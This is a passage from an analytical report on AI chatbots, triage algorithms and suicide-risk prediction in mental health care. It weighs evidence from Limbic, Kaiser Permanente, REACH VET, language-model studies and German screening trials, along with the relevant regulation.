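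NHS England's *Using an AI chatbot to streamline mental health referrals* reports that one service in Surrey wanted a chatbot because referrals were rising, recruitment was difficult, and paperwork was slowing down referrals and affecting staff wellbeing.

*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who came to nine services through Limbic with 43,294 who came to the same services by other routes.

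| | Limbic | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

Seven of the paper's eight authors held shares in Limbic. Patients also chose their own route, and those who chose the chatbot had somewhat milder problems. The analysis adjusted for severity but could not adjust for age, ethnicity or anything else about the patients who came by other routes.

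The recovery figures are too high to attribute to an intake form. Some Limbic users skipped the clinical questions, so the chatbot did little more for them than an ordinary web form would. Even so, 46.9 percent of those who finished treatment recovered. Nearly two-thirds of the recovery gap between Limbic and the other routes was therefore present without the clinical information. The group is small, at 153 people, but the most natural explanation is that people who choose a chatbot differ from people whose doctor refers them. Rollwage considers this unlikely and cites a related study, also from Limbic, in which recovery improved across whole services that adopted the chatbot.

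The shorter assessments are more believable, because clinicians who already have the questionnaire scores don't need to collect them. But the services also used those scores to book shorter appointments for milder cases, which may account for some of the 13-minute reduction.

A 2024 study by Habicht and colleagues, also from Limbic, compared referrals at 14 services that adopted the chatbot with those at 14 similar services that used online forms. Over three months, referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the chatbot services and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others. The study reports the first increase as 15 percent, but the counts give nearly 18 percent, against 6 percent in the comparison group. Referrals of Black and Asian patients rose by about 40 percent in the chatbot services, compared with 4 and 8 percent in the others, and waits did not change significantly. In their feedback, people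 from gender minorities were especially likely to mention the absence of a human as a benefit. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an outside appraisal, calls the study's findings convincing.

This study is the best evidence that automated intake can reach people whom ordinary services miss. It would support voluntary screening more than compulsory screening, because everyone in the study had gone to the website looking for help.

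About 40 percent of NHS Talking Therapies services were using the Limbic chatbot by July 2025, according to *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, allowed it to keep using Limbic and a similar chatbot from the company Wysa for three years while the companies collect better evidence. Most of the existing evidence came from the companies or from authors with ties to them, and none of Wysa's data compared its chatbot with anything else.

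NICE approved the chatbots only for gathering information. Limbic can also suggest a diagnostic label, but under the NHS manual a label should be given only after a clinician has made a full assessment, so NICE left that function out of its approval. NICE's clinical experts also objected to turning people away without an assessment, and the companies replied that their chatbots do not exclude anyone automatically.

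### Who decides at Kaiser Permanente

In California, there is a dispute over whether software has gone beyond gathering information. In July 2026, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW, 2026) complained to state and federal regulators about how Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation that both insures and treats people, sorts new mental health patients. The union represents Kaiser's therapists in Northern California.

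Until 2023, according to the union, a licensed therapist spent 10 to 15 minutes on the phone with each new patient, took a short history, assessed the risk of harm, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. Kaiser has since introduced two other intake methods. In one, clerical staff without a clinical licence read scripted questions in calls that typically last less than three minutes, and an algorithm uses the answers to route the patient. In the other, patients with anxiety or depression fill in an online "E-Visit" form with 15 multiple-choice questions and get a recommendation immediately.

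The form is much simpler than an AI agent. Eight of its questions come from the PHQ-9 and seven from a standard anxiety questionnaire. NUHW's list of the questions, like the PHQ-8, includes none about suicidal thoughts. People with thoughts of harming themselves are instead told on an opening page to call their clinic, so they have to recognise the danger and make the call themselves.

Kaiser has written that a health professional reviews E-Visit answers and that patients hear back within four hours. NUHW examined four completed forms, each with a different severity of symptoms, and found that the recommendations arrived within seconds. That speed is good evidence that no clinician had read the answers before the patient saw the recommendation, though one may have checked them later.

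Kaiser denies the central charge. In an emailed statement quoted by the news site Metodo Viral, the company said that neither AI nor administrative staff assess patients or perform clinical triage. It added that clerical staff pass urgent callers straight to a crisis therapist, and that it is hiring more people rather than cutting jobs.

Workers give a different account. Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) quotes Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker who did triage for Kaiser from 2019 until the company moved her to other duties in May 2025. Romeo (2026), in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*, reports that one triage team in Walnut Creek shrank from nine people to three in just over three years, with automated tools taking over some of the work. Both accounts could be true if Kaiser has hired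 therapists elsewhere while shrinking its triage teams.

California law allows unlicensed staff to ask a patient questions on behalf of a licensed colleague. But the state's Health and Safety Code, as quoted by Courthouse News, bars them from using the answers to "assess, evaluate, advise or make a decision" about the patient's condition. The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as a decision. If a clerk types in answers and software returns "mild to moderate", Kaiser could argue that the clerk made no decision, while NUHW could object that the patient's condition was never judged by a qualified person.

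Neither side had conceded by September 2026. About 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health workers held a 24-hour strike in March, and AI replacing jobs was a key issue. Ibarra (2026) reported in July, in *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, that Kaiser had then skipped a public hearing on the triage allegations, the second such hearing it had missed in two years. KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* notes that Kaiser is the largest health insurer for the city's employees, which gives San Francisco some leverage. The city's Board of Supervisors has since adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care, according to Gokhale (2026), in *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*.

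Kaiser has reached an agreement on AI with a different labor group, the Alliance of Health Care Unions. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, the agreement brings workers' views into decisions about AI.

### Where the saved hours go

Supporters of automated intake see assessment as a poor use of clinicians' scarce time. Rollwage cites an estimate that Talking Therapies services spend up to a quarter of their budgets on it, and argues that the time could go into treatment. NICE's clinical experts also said that less experienced staff often collect too little information at assessment and that this leads to wrong diagnoses. Some patients report severe symptoms more readily to a screen than to a person.

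Critics reply that an intake call does more than collect answers. NUHW points out that a clinician on the phone hears tone of voice and how fast someone speaks, and can ask a parent how a child has been sleeping. Patients may also pick the wrong form. Someone in the depressive phase of bipolar disorder could answer a form for anxiety and depression the same way as someone with ordinary depression, yet need different treatment. An experienced clinician might think to ask about past episodes of unusual energy. PsyCIDRA's interviewer could ask too, since it chooses its own questions, so this objection is stronger against Kaiser's form than against a good interviewing agent. But PsyCIDRA communicates only by text, so it cannot hear a patient's tone or how fast they speak.

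Critics also argue that cheap testing sends more people to the same number of clinicians. Suppose a service receives 400 referrals a month and has 400 clinician hours a month for assessments, which take as long as they did in Rollwage's study. If the service then starts screening 10,000 people a month, with the hypothetical test and 5 percent prevalence from the first worked example, it will flag 1,350 people a month, 950 of them wrongly.

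| Each month | Referrals, no chatbot | Referrals, chatbot | Referrals and screening, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to assess | 400 | 400 | 1,750 |
| Minutes per assessment | 54.4 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Hours needed | 363 | 277 | 1,213 |
| Hours available | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Hours left over | 37 | 123 | −813 |

The service could assess about 577 people a month, so the queue would grow by more than 1,170 a month and reach about 7,000 after six months. If clinicians took people in order of arrival, those who had asked for help would wait alongside a larger number who were flagged by mistake.

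The chatbot does help on a smaller scale. With its leftover hours, the service could examine everyone flagged among about 300 people screened each month without the chatbot, or about 1,300 with it. That increase depends on managers using the saved time for extra appointments, but NICE expects clinicians to spend it on better conversations with the same number of patients. The chatbot also makes referral easier, and if it raised referrals by as much as it seems to have done in Habicht and colleagues' study, the extra patients would take more than a third of the hours saved. Those who need treatment would then have to wait again. Even the Limbic patients in Rollwage's study waited about 15 days for an assessment but 76 days for treatment.

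A manager with this backlog might want to have an agent interview the flagged people, which would cost a little over $200 a month. If the agent had PsyCIDRA's accuracy, as measured against the psychologists, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 700 of the 1,350 flags would remain. That is still about four times as many people as the spare hours allow. The supporters' case therefore holds for people already seeking care, but it holds for screening only if the number screened is set by the hours available to examine them.

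### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Many proposals address these worries by leaving the final decision to a clinician. This safeguard depends on the clinician's willingness to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, either by following a wrong suggestion or by failing to look for something the output left out.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience helped, but not enough to make human review a reliable check on the suggestions.

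There is less evidence from mental health care. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs et al., 2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Recommendations from a supposed machine-learning system did not make their choices significantly more accurate overall, and wrong recommendations with a short, easy explanation made them less accurate. Systems like PsyCIDRA set out the evidence for each disorder in their reports so that experts can check them, but a clear explanation can also make a mistake more persuasive.

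Another problem is that intake systems filter what the clinician sees. NICE's clinical and patient experts worried that an algorithm might present information selectively and lead the clinician towards a wrong diagnosis. Unlike a radiologist, who can look at the whole image, a clinician with 20 minutes and a one-page summary may never learn what was left out. Mohammadi and colleagues hid the AI's reports from their psychologists, so their study measured agreement fairly but could not show how much the reports would have swayed the psychologists.

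Accurate confidence labels might help reviewers decide which reports to check most closely. On the simulated patients, direct prompting labelled 46 reports "high confidence", and 15 of those had the wrong first choice. PsyCIDRA used that label only five times and was right each time. But 19 of its 60 "moderate" reports were wrong, so a reviewer would still have to check nearly all its reports carefully.

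Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall. Nobody seems to have run a similar study of psychiatric interviews.

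At Kaiser, the greater risk is that the triage job disappears. NUHW says that new triage therapists used to watch an experienced colleague for four weeks, then work under observation, and needed about a year to become fully competent. A service that disbands its triage team loses the people who could train a new one and who would be best placed to notice the software's mistakes.

### What Illinois forbids and what it leaves open

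In Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Companies therefore may not offer the public an AI therapist, and can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks such as keeping notes. They may not allow it to:

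- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients therapeutically
- produce treatment plans or recommendations without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

An Illinois clinic probably could not use an agent like PsyCIDRA to interview patients, even if a psychologist read every report, because the Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes conversations meant to diagnose. Supporters of automated intake can fairly object that this rules out supervised use, which has the most encouraging evidence.

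It is less clear whether the Act covers screening by anyone else. An employer or app company that flagged people as possibly depressed and advised them to see a doctor could argue that this was neither diagnosis nor treatment. The ban on detecting mental states applies to what licensed professionals allow AI to do. On that reading, a psychologist could not use software to look for depression in a patient's speech, but a company with no clinicians could run the same software on thousands of employees. Regulators might reply that looking for depression is part of diagnosing it, and the Act's definition is broad enough to support that view.

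The Act also leaves the quality of human review to the professional. A therapist must approve an AI's treatment recommendation, but the Act sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many recommendations a therapist may approve in a day.

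## Predicting suicide from health records and patients' writing

Intake interviews depend on people saying how they feel, and many people at risk of suicide do not. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation on the work of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), reports that 72 percent of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Developers have therefore tried to estimate risk from existing information, mainly health records and, more recently, people's own writing.

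### How much a flag raises the risk

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82 percent and specificity from 91 to 95 percent, depending on the outcome and the type of study.

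The positive likelihood ratio (LR+) combines these two figures:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

It measures how many times more common a flag is among people who go on to harm themselves than among people who don't. The pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, just below the value of 10 that Spittal and colleagues treat as the minimum for clinical use. The ratio is convenient because it multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

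odds after a flag = odds before × LR+

About one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 9,999, which is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1 percent. Among people who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 16 percent harm themselves again within a year. Their odds are 16 to 84, and a flag with the same ratio raises them to 160 to 84, a PPV of 66 percent.

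| Outcome within a year | Risk before a flag | PPV if LR+ is 10 | PPV if LR+ is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Repeat self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

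The 66 percent PPV is for repeat self-harm. For suicide in the same patients, the PPV is only 17 percent. Both figures cover a whole year, but a hospital deciding whether to discharge someone mostly needs to know the risk over the next few days or weeks. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5 percent of people leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year but only 2.1 percent do so within four weeks. A flag with a ratio of 10 would therefore have a PPV of about 18 percent over four weeks, compared with 41 percent over a year.

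### Why some studies report much higher figures

A cohort study follows everyone in a group, so it shows the actual share who harm themselves. In a case-control study, researchers choose people who have harmed themselves and a comparison group who have not, often in equal numbers. Half the sample may therefore have harmed themselves, however rare self-harm is outside it. In such a sample, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 has a PPV of 91 percent, but in the general population the same flag would be right once in a thousand times.

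In one 2017 study in the review, about 63 percent of the sample had attempted suicide, and the algorithm had a PPV of 80 percent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be about 5 percent at the 2.1 percent rate of self-harm that Spittal and colleagues found across cohort studies.

Case-control studies can also make the algorithm itself look better. For self-harm, the pooled AUROC was 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies. AUROC is the chance that an algorithm gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap is probably because the comparison group in case-control studies is often too easy to tell apart from the people with the outcome. A Turkish study, for example, compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, but a hospital needs to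 distinguish among patients who are all unwell.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms' accuracy is "too low to be useful for screening" or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. In the cohort studies, the algorithms rated more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low-risk. The algorithms were no more accurate than older risk scales, which clinical guidelines in several countries advise against using to allocate care. The review also found that the algorithms fully met one of 12 modern screening principles and partly met another. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so the algorithms may perform even worse in ordinary use.

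### When a low PPV is good enough

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) had already objected to this kind of argument in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*. They argue that a low PPV may not matter if the response to a flag does no harm and has other benefits, such as preventing accidental deaths. They also prefer models that give clinicians a probability instead of a "high-risk" label. Fazel helped develop OxSATS, a model that does this, and so has a stake in the debate.

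In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) simulated American primary care to calculate how accurate a model must be for acting on its flags to be worth the money. The thresholds below assume a specificity of 95 percent.

| Response to a flag | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum PPV, suicide attempts | Minimum PPV, suicide deaths |
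|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and follow-up calls | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 36% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The cohort studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled had a sensitivity of about 45 percent at roughly this specificity, which meets both sensitivity thresholds. The thresholds are low because the follow-up programme is cheap, at $96 per person a year (HealthDay, 2021). At a PPV of 0.07 percent, staff would contact about 1,400 people for each one who would otherwise die by suicide, at a cost of about $137,000 for the year. The calls would prevent only some of those deaths, but they could also prevent attempts.

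In their review, Spittal and colleagues responded to Ross's calculation. They argued that a model with a sensitivity below 50 percent misses more of the people who will harm themselves than it finds, and that many of those it misses could have benefited from the same help. They would rather give every patient treated for self-harm a proper assessment and aftercare, without ranking them by risk. Their argument is convincing for hospital self-harm patients, who are few enough for a health service to follow up with all of them. It is weaker for primary care, where no service could phone everybody and choosing by estimated risk is better than choosing at random.

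A later economic model also supported using prediction. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* estimates savings of around £300 per patient assessed and a health gain equal to about four extra days in full health. Both economic models had to assume how well the response to a prediction works. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. They say the ideal test would be a randomised trial.

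The cost-effectiveness argument also covers only mild responses. An agent that could call an ambulance or prepare commitment papers, as in the example from Grabb and colleagues, would need a far higher PPV to justify doing so. *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models* defends prediction by arguing that critics confuse a prediction with the decision someone bases on it. That is a fair point when a clinician makes the decision. But a single agent could both predict and decide, and then the two steps stay separate only if the operator designs the system that way.

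### How REACH VET selects and contacts veterans

The VA has run REACH VET, the best-studied programme of this kind, since 2017. Each month, a statistical model identifies the patients with the highest estimated risk of suicide, and staff offer them more help. REACH VET isn't an AI agent, because the model only produces the list and people do everything else.

The original model is a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of facts about a person into a probability. VA researchers started with 381 variables and used machine learning to reduce them to 61, including diagnoses, medication, past suicide attempts, use of health services, age and marital status. The model covers everyone who received VA care in the previous two years, about six million people.

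The VA flags the 0.1 percent of patients with the highest risk scores at each of its facilities, rather than everyone above a fixed score. This keeps the number of flags at around 6,000 to 7,000 a month, which staff can plan for. But a veteran at a facility with many high-risk patients could go unflagged with a score that would have been high enough elsewhere.

At each facility, a coordinator opens the list, works out which clinician knows each veteran on it best and contacts that clinician. The clinician reviews the veteran's care and considers changes, such as more frequent contact, help with coping or a safety plan for what the veteran will do in a crisis. The clinician then contacts the veteran and records what was done.

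Even with a dedicated coordinator and a short list, it took years before staff reliably tried to contact flagged veterans. According to McCarthy's figures, clinicians reviewed the care of 46 percent of these veterans in March 2017, 88 percent in December 2018 and 99 percent in September 2021. The share whom staff tried to contact rose from 43 to 99 percent over the same period, and by the end 89 percent of these attempts succeeded.

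### Effects on appointments, attempts and deaths

Measuring the effect of REACH VET is difficult because people tend to enter the top tier during a bad period, and many would improve without help. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) therefore applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015 to find patients whom the programme would have flagged had it existed. They also followed patients just below the threshold, both in that earlier period and after the programme began. They estimated the effect as the extra improvement among flagged patients after accounting for these comparisons. The study included 173,313 people.

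| Outcome in the six months after a flag | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per person |
| Share of appointments missed | 1 percentage point lower |
| Psychiatric hospital admissions | 0.08 fewer per person |
| Days with an emergency department visit | 0.03 fewer per person |
| New safety plan, if the person had none in the past two years | 8 percentage points more likely |
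| Recorded suicide attempt | 5 percentage points less likely |
| Death by suicide | No detectable effect |

The fall in attempts is the most important benefit, but its size is uncertain. It was 2 percentage points before adjustment for age and sex and more than twice that afterwards, a surprisingly large change for such a simple adjustment. The groups' trends also differed slightly before anyone was flagged, which weakens the comparison.

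Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect on suicide deaths. Their two-year results are compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. They calculate that detecting a 10 percent difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients. The programme may therefore save some lives, but nobody has shown that it does. Dent and colleagues suggest that it may work less well for men and for people who use more lethal methods, both of whom are more common among people who die by suicide than among those who survive an attempt.

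The model also misses almost everyone who dies by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied it to five months of records from 2018 and checked what happened to patients over the next 30 days.

| Average month in 2018 | All patients | Flagged patients | PPV | Share of cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
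| Number of people | 6,277,109 | 6,276 | | |
| Suicides | 179 | 3.4 | 0.054% | 98.1% |
| Suicides and suicide attempts | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

The PPV was low partly because the VA flagged far more people than died. Even if all 179 people who died had been among the 6,276 flagged, the PPV would have been under 3 percent. If staff had prevented every death among the flagged veterans, about 175 others would still have died that month. The VA could flag more of these veterans by lowering the threshold, but the number flagged would grow much faster than the number of deaths among them.

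Supporters can reasonably point to the last row, where the flagged group was one patient in a thousand but accounted for about 15 percent of suicides and attempts. The model probably also meets Ross's standard for deaths, since McCarthy and colleagues found that 0.28 percent of flagged veterans died by suicide within six months, above the 0.2 percent needed to justify therapy in primary care. Yet there is still no evidence that REACH VET reduces deaths, and even an accurate enough model can achieve little if the help that follows does not prevent suicide.

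### Whom the models miss

The REACH VET list has a fixed number of places, so giving one group more weight can push other veterans off it. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project, found that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. Being a white man also raised a veteran's score. The model left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women. About one in three women and one in 50 men report military sexual trauma to the VA. The charity Disabled American Veterans had criticised the same omissions two months earlier, according to Government Executive (2024).

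Matthew Miller, then the VA's head of suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that the department had considered sexual trauma but that it was not among the strongest predictors. That may well be true, but leaving it out could still put women at a disadvantage. Women were only about 7 percent of the people McCarthy and colleagues studied, so a factor that matters mainly for women does little to improve predictions for the whole group. A model built for overall accuracy will tend to drop it. The preference for men has some basis, because male veterans do have a higher suicide rate. But VA researchers have found that the risk factors differ between men and women, which is a good reason to check how well the model works for each.

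The VA began using a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It includes sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on data from more than seven million veterans, that finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. The studies of attempts and deaths described above are all of the original model.

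Removing race from a model does not guarantee that it works equally well for everyone. Coley and colleagues tested two other suicide prediction models in 2021 on patients of mental health specialists. MDedge reports that one of them identified 41 percent of the visits that preceded a suicide among white patients, but only 3 percent among Black patients and 7 percent among American Indian and Alaska Native patients. A likely reason, according to Psychiatric News (2021), is that the models learn from health records, which are less informative about people who have had less access to care. If a doctor never diagnosed someone's depression, the record won't contain it, whether or not the model uses race.

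One study reviewed by Spittal and colleagues tested a model in an American Indian health service. The model's likelihood ratio was 1.3, so a flag barely changed the odds. Average accuracy can hide failures like this one, so an operator screening a whole country would need to publish sensitivity and PPV for each large group.

### Language models and patients' own words

The original REACH VET model uses only data that fit in a table, such as diagnoses and visits. Doctors' notes and patients' own words contain much more information. According to Government Executive (2025), the VA already has software that searches the notes of patients in specialist trauma care for signs of suicidal thoughts. Language models make it possible to search almost any text for such signs.

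Most tests of these models measure whether they agree with a person's judgment of the text. Predicting what the writer will do later is a different and harder task. Even experienced psychologists predict suicide badly, so a model could agree with one every time and still predict badly.

| Study | What the model read | What its answers were compared with | Later behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lho and colleagues | Sentences completed by psychiatric patients | Questionnaire scores | No |
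| Thomas and colleagues | Crisis chats | Ratings by four psychologists | No |
| Vowels and colleagues | Accounts of past crises | The participants' own ratings | No |
| Bloom and colleagues | Text typed on teenagers' phones | Labels from trained staff | No |

In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) used a test in which South Korean patients finish sentences about themselves and others. Patients counted as high-risk if they scored 15 or more on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts in the past week. GPT-4o classified 73 percent of patients correctly from their sentences about themselves. Nearly half of the patients were high-risk, so the share of flagged people who are actually high-risk would be far lower in a general population.

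*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared four psychologists with an open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, on 100 chat histories from a German crisis service for young people. Each judged whether 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt, were present. The researchers chose equal numbers of chats at four levels of risk and included only female users, so the sample differs from the people who normally contact the service. The risk-factor scale measures how many of these factors someone has and does not estimate their chance of suicide.

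In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a past experience of suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse and rate how serious it had been. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed well with these ratings overall, but suicidality was the hardest of the three for them to judge. The researchers say they were not trying to predict future outcomes. They compared the models with participants' own ratings partly because even structured judgments by professionals predict suicide only modestly well. They also excluded anyone currently in crisis, the group it would be most important for a screening programme to identify.

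The phone study is the closest to mass screening because it used everyday text, most of which had nothing to do with suicide. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers typed in messages, searches and other apps. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers and found 749 related to suicide, or 0.44 percent. The researchers then compared GPT-4o mini with a list of words and phrases adapted to how teenagers write.

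| | GPT-4o mini | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86% | 86% |
| PPV | 36% | 57% |
| False flags, approximately | 1,100 | 490 |

The word list did better, though a newer language model might well close the gap. But even a correct flag means only that an entry is about suicide. When staff read all 8,247 entries that the list flagged in one group of teenagers, 53 percent were about suicide. Of those, an estimated 14.5 percent, or about one in 13 of all flagged entries, expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour without joking or exaggerating. Many of the other flagged entries were jokes, insults or messages comforting a friend.

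The word list was also poor at identifying which teenagers had been suicidal. The odds that an entry was flagged were about a third higher among those with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Most of these teenagers were at high risk. In a younger group with fewer current problems, only 0.06 percent of entries were about suicide, and the list performed worse. An operator reading a whole school's messages would probably find a similarly low rate.

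Some research has tested whether text predicts later behaviour. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* studied emergency patients with suicidal thoughts and used information from their notes, such as their social circumstances, to predict later attempts. Adding this information to an existing model raised the AUROC from 0.645 to 0.734 at one site and from 0.547 to 0.680 at another, and the notes alone did almost as well as the combination. But given one patient who later attempted suicide and one who didn't, the combined model would still rank the wrong one higher about a quarter of the time at the first site and a third of the time at the second. It also relied on notes clinicians had written about people already in hospital, and most people in a mass screening programme would have no such notes.

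## Randomised trials of screening for depression and distress

REACH VET flags veterans whose risk of suicide is far above average, but nobody has shown that it saves lives. Any screening programme can identify people at risk accurately without helping them. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare people who went through it with similar people who didn't.

### Why an accurate test may help nobody

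A depressed person benefits from screening only if the test detects depression that nobody had noticed, the person then gets care they would otherwise have gone without, and the care works. In the first worked example, the test correctly flagged 40 of the 50 depressed people among the 1,000 screened. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommendation *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified. On that basis, about 20 of the 40 people correctly flagged would not already have been identified. If a quarter of those 20 start treatment because of the flag, and one in five of those treated recovers who would otherwise have stayed ill, screening 1,000 people would help one person.

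A test that found all 50 depressed people would raise that figure only to 1.25, while doubling the share who start treatment would raise it to 2. Developers of AI screening systems mostly work on accuracy, but in this example improving accuracy helps less than getting more people to start treatment.

A trial needs a comparison group because, as with REACH VET, many people would improve without help. Both groups also need the same access to care. If only the screened patients get a nurse who arranges their treatment, they may do better because of the nurse rather than the screening.

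Ideally, the comparison group would not take the test. Many trials instead test everyone and vary who learns the result. This is a fair way to measure the effect of learning the result, but it cannot detect any help or harm from answering the questions.

### Telling people their result

Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024) tested a fully automated screening programme in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*. In Germany, 4,878 adults completed the PHQ-9 online. Of these, 1,178 scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis of depression. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no result, a standard message or a tailored message. Both messages gave the result and advised the person to see a professional. The tailored message also took account of the person's symptoms, treatment preferences, health insurance and location.

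The GET.FEEDBACK.GP trial screened patients in the waiting rooms of 64 German practices. Before an appointment, 8,129 patients completed the PHQ-9, and 1,030 scored 10 or more without a current diagnosis. Researchers assigned 1,027 of them to three groups. In one group only the doctor learned the result, in another both doctor and patient did, and in the third neither did. According to *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*, study staff delivered the results in closed envelopes, and doctors and patients had time to read them before the consultation.

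| Trial | Who learned the result | Fall in PHQ-9 score after six months |
|---|---|---|
| DISCOVER | Nobody | 3.4 points |
| DISCOVER | Patient, standard message | 3.5 points |
| DISCOVER | Patient, tailored message | 3.7 points |
| GET.FEEDBACK.GP | Nobody | 4.2 points |
| GET.FEEDBACK.GP | Doctor | 4.2 points |
| GET.FEEDBACK.GP | Doctor and patient | 4.9 points |

Neither trial found a significant difference between its groups. In DISCOVER, depression scores fell by 3.7 points among people who saw the tailored message, and by almost as much among people who saw no message. Without a comparison group, the message would have appeared to cause the full 3.7-point drop.

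The most hopeful finding came from the group in which both doctors and patients learned the screening result. Patients' scores in this group fell by 0.77 points more than in the group where nobody learned it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.60 points better to 0.07 worse. A small benefit is therefore possible, but about a quarter of the patients dropped out before the six-month check, which adds to the uncertainty.

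Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025) report in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* that 95 percent of DISCOVER participants who were offered feedback opened it. Of these, 62 percent downloaded a copy and a third clicked on a link or pop-up in it. Yet those offered feedback were no more likely than the comparison group to seek help or start treatment. Most already suspected the result, since 87 percent of the 948 participants analysed had previously thought that they were or might be depressed. German health insurance covers treatment for depression, so cost was probably not the main obstacle.

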